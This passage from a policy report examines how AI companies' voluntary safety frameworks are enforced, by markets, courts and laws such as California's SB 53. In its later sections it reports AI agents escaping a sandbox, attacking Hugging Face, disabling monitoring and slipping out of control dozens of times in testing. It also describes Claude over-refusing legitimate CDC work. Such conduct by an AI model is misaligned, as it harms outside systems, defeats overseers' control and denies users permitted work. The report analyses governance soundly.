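Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and a first attempt at rules for a new technology will contain mistakes. Karnofsky says he expected the policy to change fundamentally, as his earlier projects had. His critics reply that they expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the rule that required it to stop. Both sides can cite the same revision, so they need a way to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or breaks a promise.

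The timing of a change is useful evidence of whether a company made it in good faith. Suppose Larkfield's framework says that a filter must hold out against hired testers for two weeks. A week before the launch of L8, testers get through in nine days, and Larkfield shortens the requirement to one week, explaining that real attackers give up sooner. The explanation may be true, but Larkfield had no incentive to look for it until the filter failed. Larkfield could show good faith by applying the new rule only from L9 onwards and repairing L8's filter to meet the old one. Anthropic's changes of March and May 2025 look worse than they otherwise would because they applied immediately.

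It also matters whether the company can show what it learned. When Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, it had tried the shorter interval and could describe what went wrong. It justified excluding insiders with an argument about who would attack, and outsiders can examine that argument but not the evidence behind it.

The direction of the changes can help show whether a company is learning from its mistakes. If the first rules were simply inaccurate, some should have been too strict and others too lax, and the corrections should go both ways. When nearly all of them reduce the demands on the company, learning is a poor explanation. This test can mislead, however. Anthropic may have been especially cautious when it wrote its 2023 policy, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen it. It has also added thresholds over the years, and critics have paid them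 less attention than the ones it relaxed.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to judge the direction of a change. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), progress instead had to be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, with a trend that could lead to further acceleration. Since version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much.

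AI tools might keep AI research at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half because the easy discoveries had run out. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, which meets the April version's threshold but not the July version's, because it is no faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This published reason is coherent, but the revision also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when AI was doing more and more of the research. The text can't show which consideration persuaded the people who approved it.

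In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It has taken at least some of those goals seriously. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one of them, a better way of finding weaknesses in its own filters, almost three months early. Its October roadmap also included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

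Anthropic's old promise was supposed to stop it from going ahead with a dangerous model, whereas people only learn from a report or a roadmap that it has done so. Anthropic had good evidence that the old rule was unworkable for a company acting alone. That evidence supports changing the rule, but it doesn't make the replacement as strong, and Anthropic says it is not trying to bind itself in the same way.

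A company could make these disputes easier to settle by publishing a proposed change a month before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side, and saying which current or planned models would fail the old rule but pass the new one. Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so critics usually see a change too late to influence it. The exception was the leaked bill, which critics read while it was still a draft and which Anthropic agreed to change.

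## Do customers, investors or employees make a broken promise costly?

Anthropic agreed to rewrite its bill partly because it needed legislators' goodwill. AI companies also need customers, investors, insurers and skilled staff, who could penalize a company for breaking a promise. But most buyers and investors have little to lose when a company neglects a catastrophic risk. Employees know far more about what the company does, but their contracts and shares can discourage them from speaking out.

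### Why would a customer leave?

When Larkfield published L5's system card a month late, a bank asked why and disliked the reply, but renewed its contract. For market accountability to work, the bank would have to learn of the lapse, care about it, and leave or demand a lower price. Larkfield would also have to work out why it was losing money.

A lapse is sometimes easy to discover. xAI published a model card, which any customer could read, with the dishonesty score that broke the company's own rule.

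Customers have less reason to care. If Larkfield skimps on its biology filter, the extra risk falls on the whole world, and the bank bears a tiny share. The bank may notice the filter only when it blocks legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency's request was reasonable, but it was for fewer restrictions.

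Some promises protect the buyer. A programmer wants a coding model that admits when its code doesn't work, so xAI's limit on dishonesty should matter to its customers. Market pressure ought to be strongest for promises like this one and weakest for promises about pathogens.

Customers who object to a broken promise may still have no better supplier to switch to. For example, a buyer who dislikes Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause would find that the company's main rivals had weakened theirs too.

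A large buyer could write a supplier's framework into their contract, which would give the buyer a clear standard and a right to an answer. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", whatever limits the supplier might prefer.

### Investors and the problem of measurement

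Shareholders can vote against a company's management or sell their shares, and lenders can charge higher interest. They have a financial reason to do so if a broken promise threatens profits, such as by causing a lawsuit or driving away customers, but not if it gets a product to market sooner. Other shareholders' votes have little effect at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company.

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks in a prospectus, as Anthropic would in the share offering it was preparing in the autumn of 2026. The prospectus could give investors useful information about the company's safety framework, but it can also protect the company. If it warns that the company may not always follow the framework, investors have weaker grounds for complaint when the company doesn't.

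Even a real loss of sales would be hard to detect. Suppose Larkfield has 400 business customers and about 12 leave in a normal quarter. In the quarter after the late card, 16 leave. Chance alone could easily produce four extra departures. Only Larkfield has the figures or can ask those customers why they left.

Researchers can compare a listed company's share price with the rest of the market when news of a lapse breaks, but other news can move the price at the same time. On 2 April 2025, the day Google told reporters that its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was forthcoming, Donald Trump announced tariffs that sent shares down across the market. It would also be hard to measure how customers reacted when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic announced the change on 24 February 2026, and three days later Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Either event could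 have led a customer to cancel a contract that spring.

### Insurers are withdrawing

An insurer has a better reason than most customers to care about safeguards, because it pays when they fail. If an insurer covered Larkfield's customers against damage caused by L5, it could ask how long testers needed to get past the filter and set its premiums accordingly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how companies could improve their governance to get lower premiums, and how those improvements could become industry standards.

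But insurers have been leaving the market instead. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that another insurer, Berkley, wrote for several kinds of policy, including the insurance that protects company directors against lawsuits. The exclusion applies to both the use and the development of AI.

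The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also be quietly reducing cover through new definitions in their standard forms. A business could then hold several policies, none of which fully covers its AI risks.

A blanket insurance exclusion gives a developer no reward for being careful, since the insurer won't cover the risk either way. It might make customers choosier, because they would have to bear their own losses. But that would not help with harm to people who never bought the product.

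Insurance would be a weak restraint on the worst risks even if insurers came back. Policies cap payouts, so an insurer that owes at most $100 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance is more promising for smaller harms. Insurance Journal points out that policyholders can resist exclusions when they renew, and PYMNTS reports that startups are starting to offer the missing cover. If those startups inspect a developer's safeguards before quoting a price, they will set a standard, judge whether the developer meets it, and charge more if it doesn't.

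### The Pentagon punishes a limit

One customer, the Department of War, penalized Anthropic heavily over its safety policies, but for the company's restraint rather than for a broken promise.

The dispute concerned Anthropic's usage policy for military customers, not its framework. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had accepted these terms, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

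On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March.

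More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic itself estimated, in a lawsuit, that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its agreement with the department. An injunction in late March limited the immediate damage, but the estimate suggests that the threat to Anthropic's other business mattered far more than the lost contract.

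Like any customer, the department was free to choose another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed. But an ordinary customer can't forbid other companies to deal with a firm it dislikes. Lin treated the measures as a use of the government's sovereign power, not its power as a buyer. The case is therefore only partly an example of market accountability.

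The government argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do.

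Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what its models could safely do. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

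Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude either, so it would struggle to notice if its customer broke the rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that Dario Amodei faced questions about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

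Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Lin struck down one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract to say "we are very close here".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

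Both courts took into account that nobody fully understands how these models work. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so she didn't see this as a reason to single out Anthropic. At the May hearing in Washington, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that trust in a supplier matters more when its model is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

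On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

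The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two limits, judged them and penalized the company for them. But it was enforcing its own demand, so the penalty gave Anthropic a reason to abandon the restraint it had publicly promised. Anthropic kept the limits anyway. Its competitors could see that they might be penalized for doing the same, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place there.

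Customers can change a company's policy without making threats. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but the Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and sought defence partnerships.

Some investors have defended Anthropic's restraint. A group including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief in Washington supporting the company. Other investors had contacted the company with worries about the designation.

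### What employees can do

Employees can supply evidence that outsiders lack, because they run the tests, read the drafts and know whether training continued after a model crossed a threshold. They can also judge whether what they see complies with the framework, and those who leave may be hard to replace.

But many employees own shares in the company and would lose money if it fell behind. They may also trust their employer too much, as some Anthropic staff arguably did when they told outsiders that its policy was binding.

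Public pressure over its treatment of employees led OpenAI to change its exit agreements. These barred departing staff from criticising the company, and staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. In May 2024, after several safety researchers had resigned and Vox had published the terms, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. In June, current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. In July, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

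Judging by the order of events, publicity probably led to OpenAI's change, and the letter may have led to Anthropic's. The changes made it easier for former staff to speak but did not alter how the companies test or release models.

Employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. Lin cited a brief from 38 people working in AI, who argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. The brief probably wasn't decisive, because the government had not disputed that its actions could discourage speech.

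An employee who resigns in protest can no longer push for change from inside the company. Suppose the head of biology testing at Larkfield quits because the company released L8 with a filter that had failed its test. Outsiders learn that something is wrong, but her confidentiality agreement stops her from saying what. Larkfield replaces her with someone who was happy with the launch, and nobody objects the next time.

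She could have reported the breach inside the company instead. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. A zero can mean that it found no information. These are the overall averages and four of the individual scores:

| Company | Overall | Protects reports of framework breaches | Separate channel for complaints about top executives | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can't block safety reports | Monitors for retaliation afterwards |
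|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four leading companies explicitly protect staff who report a breach of the framework. This gives employees a standard to report against and somewhere to take their evidence, but someone else must act on it. At Larkfield, the chief executive caused the late system card, so a report that ended up with him would have achieved little. OpenAI and Google get full marks for having a channel that avoids this problem, while Anthropic and Meta get zero. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its framework, under which all reports would ultimately reach its chief AI officer, among others.

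Employees may also want to report concerns outside the company. Anthropic and Google score 10 for protecting reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies, while OpenAI and Meta score zero. State laws now protect some of these reports regardless of company policy. Only Google gets full marks for protecting staff who go to the press as a last resort, but its scores rest largely on its survey answers because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy.

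Meta's treatment of a former employee may discourage others, including its AI researchers, from speaking out. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir about the company, though not about frontier AI. Meta said she had violated a non-disparagement agreement, and an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces $50,000 for each breach.

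Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a company has retaliated. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as its reason. An engineer at Google DeepMind says the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes.

The institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation case at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. That could mean nobody had anything serious to report, managers dealt with the reports, or staff kept quiet. Annual whistleblowing figures, which Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish, would help outsiders tell which explanation is right. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their own whistleblowing systems work.

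## When can a court or regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

If Larkfield were in California, its head of biology testing could have reported what she knew about L8's filter to the state's attorney general, even if her confidentiality agreement forbade it. A law in force since 1 January 2026 protects such reports. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the attorney general could seek a fine if Larkfield had broken its framework by releasing L8.

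Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have now attached penalties to promises that companies first made voluntarily. Older consumer-protection laws can also apply to a company that misleads people about safety. But most of these laws let the company decide what to promise, and the first disputes have not been resolved.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

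A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If Larkfield wrote that it "considers outside assessment case by case", it would have described its approach as required, and the attorney general would struggle to fine it for never hiring an assessor.

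Other duties don't depend on how the company words its framework:

- By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. A system card can serve for this.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
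- It must send the same office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These stay confidential.
- It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

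The deadline for the summary rules out the kind of delay that occurred in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. But the statute exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might call its release "experimental", as Google did, to claim the exemption. A court could reject that label.

The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Suppose L8 would earn Larkfield $5 million a week and its filter needs seven weeks of repairs. Keeping the promise would delay $35 million in sales. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general might count several, but even thirty maximum fines would total only $30 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million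 and added the good-faith exception.

The amendments also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The statute still covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, such as Larkfield's head of biology testing. It protects them if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper.

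SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a company to remove a safeguard, the company could therefore no longer have a state-law duty to keep it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with the governor, legislators dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million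 and $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to control the risk, whatever they have promised. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

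A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. A signatory agrees to write a framework, give it to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and report on each model before releasing it in Europe. The framework must address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The signatory also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has defined, which is a kind of pause commitment. Anthropic remained a signatory when it dropped its own pause commitment.

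Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed too. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of demands that went beyond the Act. It has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in another way that it meets them.

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code, promises that its filter will withstand hired testers for two weeks, and releases a model whose filter lasts nine days. The Commission can't fine Larkfield just for breaking the Code, because the Code isn't law. The Commission would have to find that Larkfield had failed to control the risk as the Act requires, and the broken promise would be good evidence of that. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is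 €600 million.

The Code gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Mistral, for example, never published the framework it promised at Seoul. As a signatory of the Code, it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, but it has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

| Law | In force | What it can punish | Who can act | Largest penalty |
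|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Breaking one's own framework, late or missing reports, false statements | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due 1 January 2027 | Much the same | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Failing to assess or reduce systemic risk, or to cooperate with the regulator | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
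| California's Unfair Competition Law | Decades old | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property | $2,500 per violation in government suits, plus court orders |

### When is a safety promise a deceptive statement?

Consumer-protection law can punish a company for misleading the public, even though it doesn't require the company to promise anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but it doesn't count boasts too vague to be true or false.

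Larkfield might say that it cares deeply about safety, which nobody could disprove. If it says that outside experts tested L8 before release, and none did, it has made a false statement of fact. A promise to pause is harder to classify, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was a lie. The promise is deceptive if Larkfield never meant to keep it, or quietly drops it but keeps advertising it. A deception claim over Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise would face this difficulty, since the policy had always allowed amendments and Anthropic announced the change.

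American cases show that it matters how specific a promise is. Snapchat told users that their messages disappeared, although recipients had easy ways to save them. In 2014 it settled with the FTC and accepted twenty years of independent privacy monitoring. But Hewlett-Packard's shareholders lost when they sued over a chief executive who had broken the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that such codes express aspirations and don't guarantee that everyone will follow them. This was a securities case, but a court could say the same of an AI safety framework full of "may" and "aim to".

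Safety promises also tend to concern a company's conduct more than its products. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let Marc Kasky, an activist, sue Nike over allegedly false statements about working conditions in its contractors' factories, even though the statements didn't describe the shoes. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California voters have since limited such private suits to people who have lost money or property, which would exclude most people a dangerous model puts at risk.

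The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. An order could similarly turn a company's vague safety promise into a precise legal duty, but only after the FTC had caught the company making a deceptive statement.

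### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

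OpenAI's framework lists several safeguards for models rated High for cybersecurity. The disputed clause requires protection against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its overseers or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before the release.

The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the protection whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that the protection is necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

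OpenAI explained the clause in the system card, which came out with the model. By then, the clause would otherwise have constrained the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, adds that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same view.

If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model did not, relying on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety group, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

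Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also hesitate to punish someone under an unclear rule. Both principles are settled, but no precedent establishes which one applies to a safety framework that a statute has made binding. The good-faith exception wouldn't resolve this, because it protects OpenAI's public statements that it complied, and the statute has no similar exception for failing to comply.

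OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires a company to follow a plan that it chose and can amend, and to be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. An outsider who thinks a company has broken its framework can complain to the office but can't make it act, and may never learn whether the office investigated.

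The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. The attack shows why the clause was worth arguing about, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the disputed autonomy, because it involved newer models.

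### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state as a critical safety incident. Most of the statute's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED says the statute excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is a little narrower. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior",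 and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

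Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. He also makes a claim that doesn't depend on what OpenAI told people, which is that it failed to follow "its own internal policies". A framework could matter here because a company that tells the public it follows a policy may be deceiving them if it doesn't. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim.

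The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. If he won on that ground alone, the case would show that a state can restrain dangerous testing, but it would not settle whether a company can be held to a voluntary promise.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies California seeks: court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. That $2,500 is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be large because courts can count thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each communication.

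The case has already produced information that voluntary reporting had not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Bonta could subpoena the company, whereas METR's investigators needed an invitation. But he complains that OpenAI responded mostly with published material and redacted documents.

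OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out his company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. On 5 December the suit was less than three weeks old and its allegations were unproven.

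Bonta may also be able to act under an agreement he signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the binding agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. OpenAI needed his approval for the restructuring, so he could obtain promises that had legal force and named who could hold the company to account.

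Other states have also relied on general law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the dangers of ChatGPT under a deceptive-practices statute (PPC Land, 2026) with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Alabama issued a subpoena after the Hugging Face attack and announced it in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

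### Do companies promise less when a promise can cost them?

A company that could be fined for breaking its framework can protect itself by promising less. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty would have been far easier to enforce than a rival's "meaningful uplift" standard, so a cautious lawyer would advise against publishing another limit like it.

The best evidence that companies separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wrote it to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, this leaves Anthropic's detailed promises without legal force and makes only vague ones binding. OpenAI also keeps a governance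 framework for legal purposes alongside its Preparedness Framework.

But the separation may protect Anthropic less than Gallagher suggests. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy looks like one. Bonta could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both. Even if he lost that argument, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the policy, it could not defend itself by saying the policy was voluntary.

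There is also a case for keeping two documents. Anthropic presents its policy as a statement of good practice that can go further than the law requires. If the company could be fined over any part of it, it might delete the experimental parts, such as its schedule for risk reports. Employees and outsiders would then lose a standard they can use now.

Fear of fines doesn't explain Anthropic's largest retreat very well. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already moved its legal compliance into the other document. It cited competition and unworkable rules as its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had also loosened their frameworks in 2024 and 2025, before any American law could punish them for a breach. The maximum fine is also too small to give a company much reason to rewrite its policies. Companies probably worry more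 about a lawsuit that exposes internal records.

A good test would be to compare the companies' frameworks from before 2026 with their current legal and voluntary documents, scoring them all on criteria like those of Stelling and colleagues. If the legal documents were vaguer but the voluntary ones were as specific as before, companies would be separating their promises from their legal duties. If both had become vaguer, and more so at companies the law covers than at others, the threat of penalties would be a more likely cause.

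Penalties may also discourage companies from disclosing risks. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, and asked a court to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the companies' own warnings. For example, it quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus on harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Bonta likewise cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. A company's lawyers could conclude that it should disclose less, but Bonta also complains about the unpublished incidents, so withholding information is legally risky too.

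Legislators could set minimum contents for a framework, so that a company can't escape a duty by writing a vaguer framework. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where an expert body, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the standards that companies must meet. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best rules. The European Code compromises between these positions by naming the dangers and procedures that every framework must cover but letting each company propose its own thresholds, which the AI Office can question.

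### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. The White House has wanted a single national approach since at least December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

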